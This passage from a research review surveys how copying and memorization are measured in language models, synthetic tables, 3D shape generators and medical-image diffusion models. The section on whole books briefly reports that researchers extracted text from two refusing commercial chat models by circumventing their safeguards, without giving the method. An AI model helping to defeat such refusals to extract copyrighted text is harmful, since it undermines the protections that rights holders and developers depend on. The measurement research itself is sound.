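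The audit also doesn't measure image quality, so MemBench's scores are still needed for that. At the benchmark's target of 5, adjusting the encoding lowered the CLIP score on trigger prompts only from 0.273 to 0.269 and did not lower it on ordinary prompts. Together, the results suggest that this method stops most typical copying with little trade-off, and that the larger trade-off comes from removing the last few per cent of copies. However, the two studies used slightly different procedures. Majhi and Bagchi adjusted the encoding for one random starting point at a time, while MemBench's version adjusts it for ten together.

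## How is copying measured in text, tables, 3D shapes and medical scans?

SSCD, the copy detector used in most of the tests on Stable Diffusion, was trained to recognize copied photographs. It cannot compare passages of text or rows of a table, and it does badly on brain scans and 3D models. Researchers working with these data must choose another measure of similarity, check that it finds copies, and estimate how similar new examples would be by chance. Text is the easiest case because researchers can use the language model's own probabilities instead of a distance measure.

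### Text: can the model continue a training passage?

The standard test prompts a model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data. The model continues by greedy decoding, always picking the most likely next token. If its next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extractable.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, explain what this test misses. In ordinary use, a language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may often produce a passage that greedy decoding never reaches. Probabilistic extraction, which Hayes and colleagues proposed in 2025, therefore uses the probability of the exact continuation. For a training passage z with a prefix of a tokens and a continuation of T tokens, it is

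$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+T} \Pr(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1})$$

The passage counts as extractable if p_z is at least 0.001, or one success in a thousand attempts. This threshold is strict. To meet it over 50 tokens, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.87 on average. If it gave each one a probability of 0.5, p_z would be about one in 10¹⁵. Computing p_z takes a single pass through the model, without generating any text.

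In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact continuation. The greedy test missed it because greedy decoding produced a slightly different one. Cooper and colleagues therefore also count near-verbatim continuations, which differ from the original by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

There are too many of these variants to list, more than 10¹² even with only two replaced tokens. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate near the 0.001 threshold needs about 100,000 samples per passage. The method instead runs a beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, and then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. This sum is a lower bound because it leaves out some variants, and it takes about as much computation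 as 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the total probability is at least 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text.

The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data that each test counted as extractable from the model.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | 2.57% |

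The strictest test finds less than a quarter of what the broadest one finds. Rates stayed close to zero on a control set of 5,000 Wikipedia passages that appeared after the model's training data ended. Although later texts are a poor control for dataset inference, they are a much better one here because a slight shift in a model's probabilities will not make it reproduce 50 tokens verbatim.

Exact matching also misses more copying in larger models. In Llama 2's continuations of *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages that only the near-verbatim test caught rose from 76 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 1,606 for the 70-billion one. Many of the differences from the book were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

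### Whole books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a chat model usually don't reveal its probabilities, so outsiders have to measure copying from its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They then calculated near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact stretches. Short matches don't count because they could arise by chance.

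For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, recall was 76.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for xAI's Grok 3, both with plain requests. The other two models refused such requests, but the researchers got text from them by circumventing their safeguards, so a refusal is not evidence that a model hasn't memorized a book.

Most of the experiments on eleven in-copyright books gave a recall of 10% or less. Even that may overstate recall for an average book, because Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorized in another model. They also used the settings that worked best for each model, so they make no claim about which model carries the greater risk.

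### CopyBench: copied wording, copied plots and usefulness

Neither of these studies measures what the model is good for, and both look only for copied wording. A story that retells a novel's plot in new words can also infringe copyright. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, built a benchmark that measures both kinds of copying and usefulness:

- **Literal copying.** The model receives 200 words from one of 16 novels and continues. The benchmark compares its output with the novel's next 50 words using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. A score above 0.8 counts as a copy.
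- **Non-literal copying.** The model receives the start of a story based on an event in one of 118 novels and must write an original story. GPT-4 has already drawn up a list of about 20 key events from a study guide's summary, and another language model checks which of them the story contains. More than five shared events count as event copying, and more than three shared characters as character copying.
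- **Usefulness.** The benchmark tests whether the model can answer questions about the books, and a language model rates how fluent its writing is.

The table compares two sizes of Llama 3.

| Measure | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.2% | 10.5% |
| Event copying | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| Character copying | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Fact recall (0 to 100) | 18.6 | 40.0 |

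(The paper's abstract gives 5.9% instead of 6.9%.) The larger model copies more and recalls far more facts about the books. Copying and fact recall rose together across the models Chen and colleagues tested, so ranking models by copying alone would favour those that recall few facts about literature.

MemFree decoding, a countermeasure that stops the model from repeating word sequences found in the protected texts, reduced literal copying but not non-literal copying. GPT-4 copied less wording than GPT-3.5 but more events and characters. Both would look like improvements on a benchmark that measured only wording.

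The non-literal scores are less certain. When people checked a subset of the stories, the automatic check for characters had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The check for events scored 0.76, so it could easily misclassify stories near the threshold. Two stories with the same opening can also share events by coincidence, and a model may know a plot from reviews and study guides without having trained on the novel. Testing models on novels published after their training would show how often stories cross the thresholds by coincidence.

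Copying of style is even harder to measure. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most methods for text still rely on shared word sequences or general similarity scores, which are poor at identifying parallels in structure or style.

### Tables: distance to the closest record

Hospitals, banks and statistics offices use generative models to produce synthetic tables that they can share in place of real records. The usual check for copying is the distance to the closest record (DCR), which measures how far each synthetic row is from the most similar training row. Numerical columns usually contribute their Euclidean distance, and each categorical column, such as occupation, adds a fixed amount if the two rows differ.

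Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, describe how companies and researchers turn this distance into a privacy test:

$$\mathrm{DCR}_{5\%}(\text{synthetic}, \text{training}) \ge \mathrm{DCR}_{5\%}(\text{held-out}, \text{training})$$

The test measures the distance from each synthetic row to the training set and takes the 5th percentile, the value that only the closest 5% of rows fall below. It does the same for a held-out set of real records. A synthetic table passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large as that of the held-out set. The held-out records give the test a proper baseline, and many papers rely on this test alone to claim that their synthetic data are private.

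Yao and colleagues checked it against membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' objection to such attacks on commercial models does not apply here, because Yao and colleagues trained hundreds of generators with a given record and hundreds without it, so they knew which ones had seen the record.

The researchers combined three older kinds of generator with three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed the DCR test. In most combinations, the attack still had an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant share of the records that the researchers had selected as likely to be vulnerable, and at least 0.8 for some. To rule out an effect of this selection, they attacked all 1,000 training records in one combination. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54, although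 every table passed the DCR test.

All 20 tables from two diffusion models also passed the DCR test. Yet an attack with access to the internals of one of the models, TabDDPM, identified more than 20% of the training records in every table without misidentifying any of the 200 records that weren't used for training. With only 200 such records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%, but even at that rate the attack would show a clear leak.

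The average distance, which some researchers use to rank generators by privacy, predicted attack success no better. A larger distance should mean a less successful attack, so the correlation should be negative. For the diffusion models, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.47, though each is based on only ten tables.

The distance can miss a leak that is confined to one column. In a US census dataset, only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as country of origin. When the training data included that person's record, 92% of the synthetic tables from one type of GAN contained the value, and when it did not, none did. Anyone who sees the value can therefore infer that the person was in the training data. The distance missed this leak because it gives one column little weight among 15. The synthetic rows with the value differed from the person's record in other columns, and they were not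 even the closest rows to it.

As with the three-sample test, poor samples can cause DCR to miss copies, even when whole rows are copied. Suppose 4% of the synthetic rows are exact copies and the other 96% are so poor that they all lie farther from the training set than the 5th-percentile distance for held-out rows. The 5th-percentile distance for synthetic rows then comes from the poor rows, so the table passes.

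### Variants of the test for tables

Some researchers start from the real rows instead. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) measures the distance from each training row and each held-out row to its nearest synthetic row, then divides a low percentile of the training distances by the same percentile of the held-out distances. A ratio below 1 means that training rows have closer synthetic neighbours than unseen rows do. Both groups are compared with the same synthetic rows, so a difference in their sizes has little effect on the ratio. Stein and colleagues corrected C_T for images in the same way.

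Other variants depend heavily on the relative sizes of the synthetic and held-out sets. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a test that measures the share of training rows that lie closer to the synthetic data than to the held-out data, and treats a share well above 50% as a leak. If the synthetic set is four times as large as the held-out set, even a perfect generator will score about 80%, because a training row's nearest neighbor is four times as likely to come from the synthetic set.

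*Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson, 2026) trained diffusion models on a table of 20 brain measurements per person, such as the volume of the hippocampus, and held out 20% of the people. To make the comparison fair, the training set was cut down to the size of the held-out set, with the same mix of ages and sexes. For each generated row, the distance to the nearest training row was then divided by the distance to the nearest held-out row. Generated rows were closer to the training set 49.8% of the time for one network and 50.0% for the other, about the 50% expected from a model that copies nothing.

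The correction discards about three-quarters of the training rows, so the originals of most copies are no longer in the comparison. If 1% of the generated rows were exact copies, the share would rise only from 50% to about 50.1%. The result therefore rules out heavy copying but not rare copying.

Whitbread and colleagues report this check beside several measures of quality. One tests whether the model's range for 90% of healthy people of a certain age contains about 90% of the held-out people. For a model that doctors might use to spot unusual brains, this is more informative than a general score such as the Fréchet distance.

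A small distance can also occur without copying. *CoRTeC* (2026) compares each synthetic census row's distance to 6,513 training rows with its distance to 6,513 held-out rows. One fine-tuned generator produced rows very close to the training data, but the comparison showed that they were typical rows, not copies. The same effect caused the false alarm for Majhi and Bagchi's concentrated Gaussian.

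### 3D shapes: a distance checked by people

*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* tested seven ways to compare 3D shapes before using any of them to look for copying. The team took 133 chairs, cars, airplanes and tables from generators that visibly copied, used each measure to find the closest training shape to each one, and judged by eye whether the two were nearly identical. Light Field Distance, a measure from 2003, did best. It draws the silhouette of each shape from ten viewpoints, describes each silhouette with a list of numbers, and adds up the differences between the two shapes. DINOv2 and SSCD, which the team applied to rendered pictures of the shapes, did poorly.

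The comparison favours measures that find the originals of obvious copies. The team left out any shape for which none of the seven measures found a match, so copies that all seven missed did not count against any of them. The team also didn't test whether the measure gives sensible distances for shapes that are not copies, although the next step depends on those distances.

The researchers compared Z_U, the rank statistic from the three-sample test, only between models with similar Fréchet distances to held-out shapes, to control for quality. For published generators, they assumed high quality without measuring it.

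With 100 generated and 100 held-out chairs, Z_U for five published generators ranged from −7.02 to +9.25. At −7.02, a generated chair was farther from the training set than a held-out one in only about 21% of pairs, and the samples included near-exact replicas of training chairs. At +9.25, the share was about 88%, and the chairs looked clearly new to the researchers. For larger recent models, tested against their full training sets, Z_U ranged from −2.19 to +1.07. The researchers read this as limited memorization, though rare copies would be hard to detect with 100 samples.

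The control for quality matters more in their own training experiments, where they trained a text-to-shape diffusion model on 50,000 objects and tracked both scores. The Fréchet distance to held-out shapes stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, but Z_U kept falling, which indicates growing memorization. The Fréchet distance to the training shapes also kept improving, so a developer who watched only that distance would have mistaken memorization for better quality.

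The researchers also tried to reduce copying by giving each training shape a random quarter-turn. This slowed training, but the model eventually reached a similar Fréchet distance with a Z_U of −1.66 instead of −3.12. With 2,500 shapes on each side, this means a generated shape was farther away in 48.6% of pairs instead of 47.5%. The gain is small, and the evidence for it is weak because each Z_U value has a chance error of about 1.

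Copying was strongest at a moderate classifier-free guidance setting of 3 and weaker below and above it. For one prompt about a table lamp, the distance to the nearest training shape was 1,076 at that setting and at least 2,610 at every other setting. The paper suggests that very strong guidance makes the model concentrate on part of the prompt, such as the lamp's base, so it no longer reproduces the whole object.

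### Brain scans and chest X-rays

Healthy brains look much alike, but the fine detail of a brain scan can identify a patient, so a detector must ignore the general likeness and respond to the detail. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) start from the Structural Similarity Index (SSIM), an older formula that compares two images patch by patch. SSIM is slow and works only if the scans line up exactly. They trained a network, DeepSSIM, to turn each scan into a list of numbers so that the similarity between two lists matches the SSIM of the aligned scans. During training they flipped and rotated the images and changed their contrast to teach the network to ignore such changes.

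A pair of scans counts as a duplicate if its similarity is at least 0.85, and as similar if it is between 0.6 and 0.85. The final score is the share of training scans for which the model produced at least one duplicate, whereas a memorization ratio is the share of generated samples that are copies. A model that copies one patient's scan 100 times can have the same memorization ratio as a model that copies 100 patients' scans once each, but the second exposes 100 times as many people.

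Two earlier scores make a similar distinction. The average memorization score sorts pairs of generated and training images by how similar they are, and the unique memorization score counts distinct memorized images. Both use SSCD. Scardace and colleagues use the unique score as a baseline to improve on, rather than building on it.

To provoke copying for the test, they trained a diffusion model on slices of brain scans, repeating each slice up to 15 times and giving each a caption with its own identification number. Three experts then sorted 13,170 pairs of real and generated slices into duplicates, similar pairs and different pairs. The researchers ran every detector on the original pairs and again after flipping, rotating or changing the contrast of the images. In the table, F1 is an average over the three classes.

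| Detector | F1, aligned pairs | F1, altered pairs | Duplicates found, altered pairs | Flagged duplicates that were real, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSSIM | 81.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| SSIM | 99.98% | 30.3% | 1.5% | 94.7% |
| Unique memorization score | 29.5% | 30.8% | 99.9% | 31.6% |
| Detector by Dar and colleagues | 26.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 80.4% |

The unique memorization score found nearly every duplicate, but more than two-thirds of the pairs it flagged were not duplicates. A stricter cut-off would not have fixed this. On a measure of how well the scores separate the three classes at any cut-off, where 1 is ideal, SSCD scored close to zero and DeepSSIM scored 0.34.

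SSIM's near-perfect result on aligned pairs is somewhat suspicious, because people who sort thousands of scans by eye seldom agree with any formula 99.98% of the time. The experts' labels may not have been fully independent of SSIM. If so, the test favours DeepSSIM, which learned to imitate SSIM. The researchers also trained DeepSSIM on pairs from the same pool of real and generated scans as the test pairs, so its accuracy on scans from other generators is unknown.

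After retraining, DeepSSIM again did better than its rivals on altered pairs of chest X-rays, with an F1 of 76.4%. Only 62% of the pairs it flagged as duplicates were real duplicates, so a hospital would still have to check each flagged pair. Comparing every pair of brain scans took DeepSSIM about a minute and SSIM almost ten hours.

DeepSSIM does not include a score for image quality. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* trained four diffusion models to generate images of five-day-old embryos. The researchers tried three guidance settings and chose the final version of each model by weighing FID (quality) against SSCD similarity (copying). They computed FID against 1,000 held-out images and took 14.7, the FID between two sets of real embryo images, as a realistic target. Their models scored between 21.7 and 23.6 at the lowest guidance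 setting and up to 34.7 at the highest.

They set the SSCD cut-off at 0.85 by altering real images, recording the similarity scores and inspecting pairs across the range. They found no sign of copying at any setting, so most of the choices were probably based on FID. The brain-scan results also cast doubt on the SSCD check. If SSCD cannot separate copies from lookalikes among brain scans, it may not work for embryo images either, whatever the cut-off.

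### What carries over from one kind of data to another

A held-out baseline is useful everywhere, but it matters more when matches often happen by chance. A 50-token match almost never happens by chance, so Cooper and colleagues needed their control passages only to confirm that the test works. Two census records can easily agree on age, occupation and country, so a close match in a table isn't evidence of copying without a baseline. DeepSSIM's final score has no baseline, since it does not measure how many scans from patients outside the training set would also have a "duplicate" among the samples.

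Researchers also need to check the distance metric against independent evidence. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, the same text-to-shape model had a Z_U of +15.70 with DINOv2, +2.49 with SSCD and −5.60 with Light Field Distance. Only the last value indicates copying, and it is credible because people had confirmed the matches that Light Field Distance finds. For tables, the membership attacks by Yao and colleagues provided this check, and DCR failed it.

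Cut-offs set for other data don't carry over, so the embryo study had to find its own. Comparisons between kinds of data are just as unreliable. The 3D study concludes that diffusion models memorize images more readily than shapes, based partly on a Z_U of −8.71 for images with SSCD and −5.60 for shapes with Light Field Distance. But those values come from different distances, and each image showed its object from only one side, which left less to memorize.

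The definition of a copy also depends on the type of data. A chair rotated by 90 degrees is still the same chair, so when the 3D researchers trained with rotated shapes, they compared all four orientations. A mirrored brain scan still shows the same patient. In a table, one rare value can expose a person even if the rest of the row is new. In a novel, the plot can be copied without any matching sentences.
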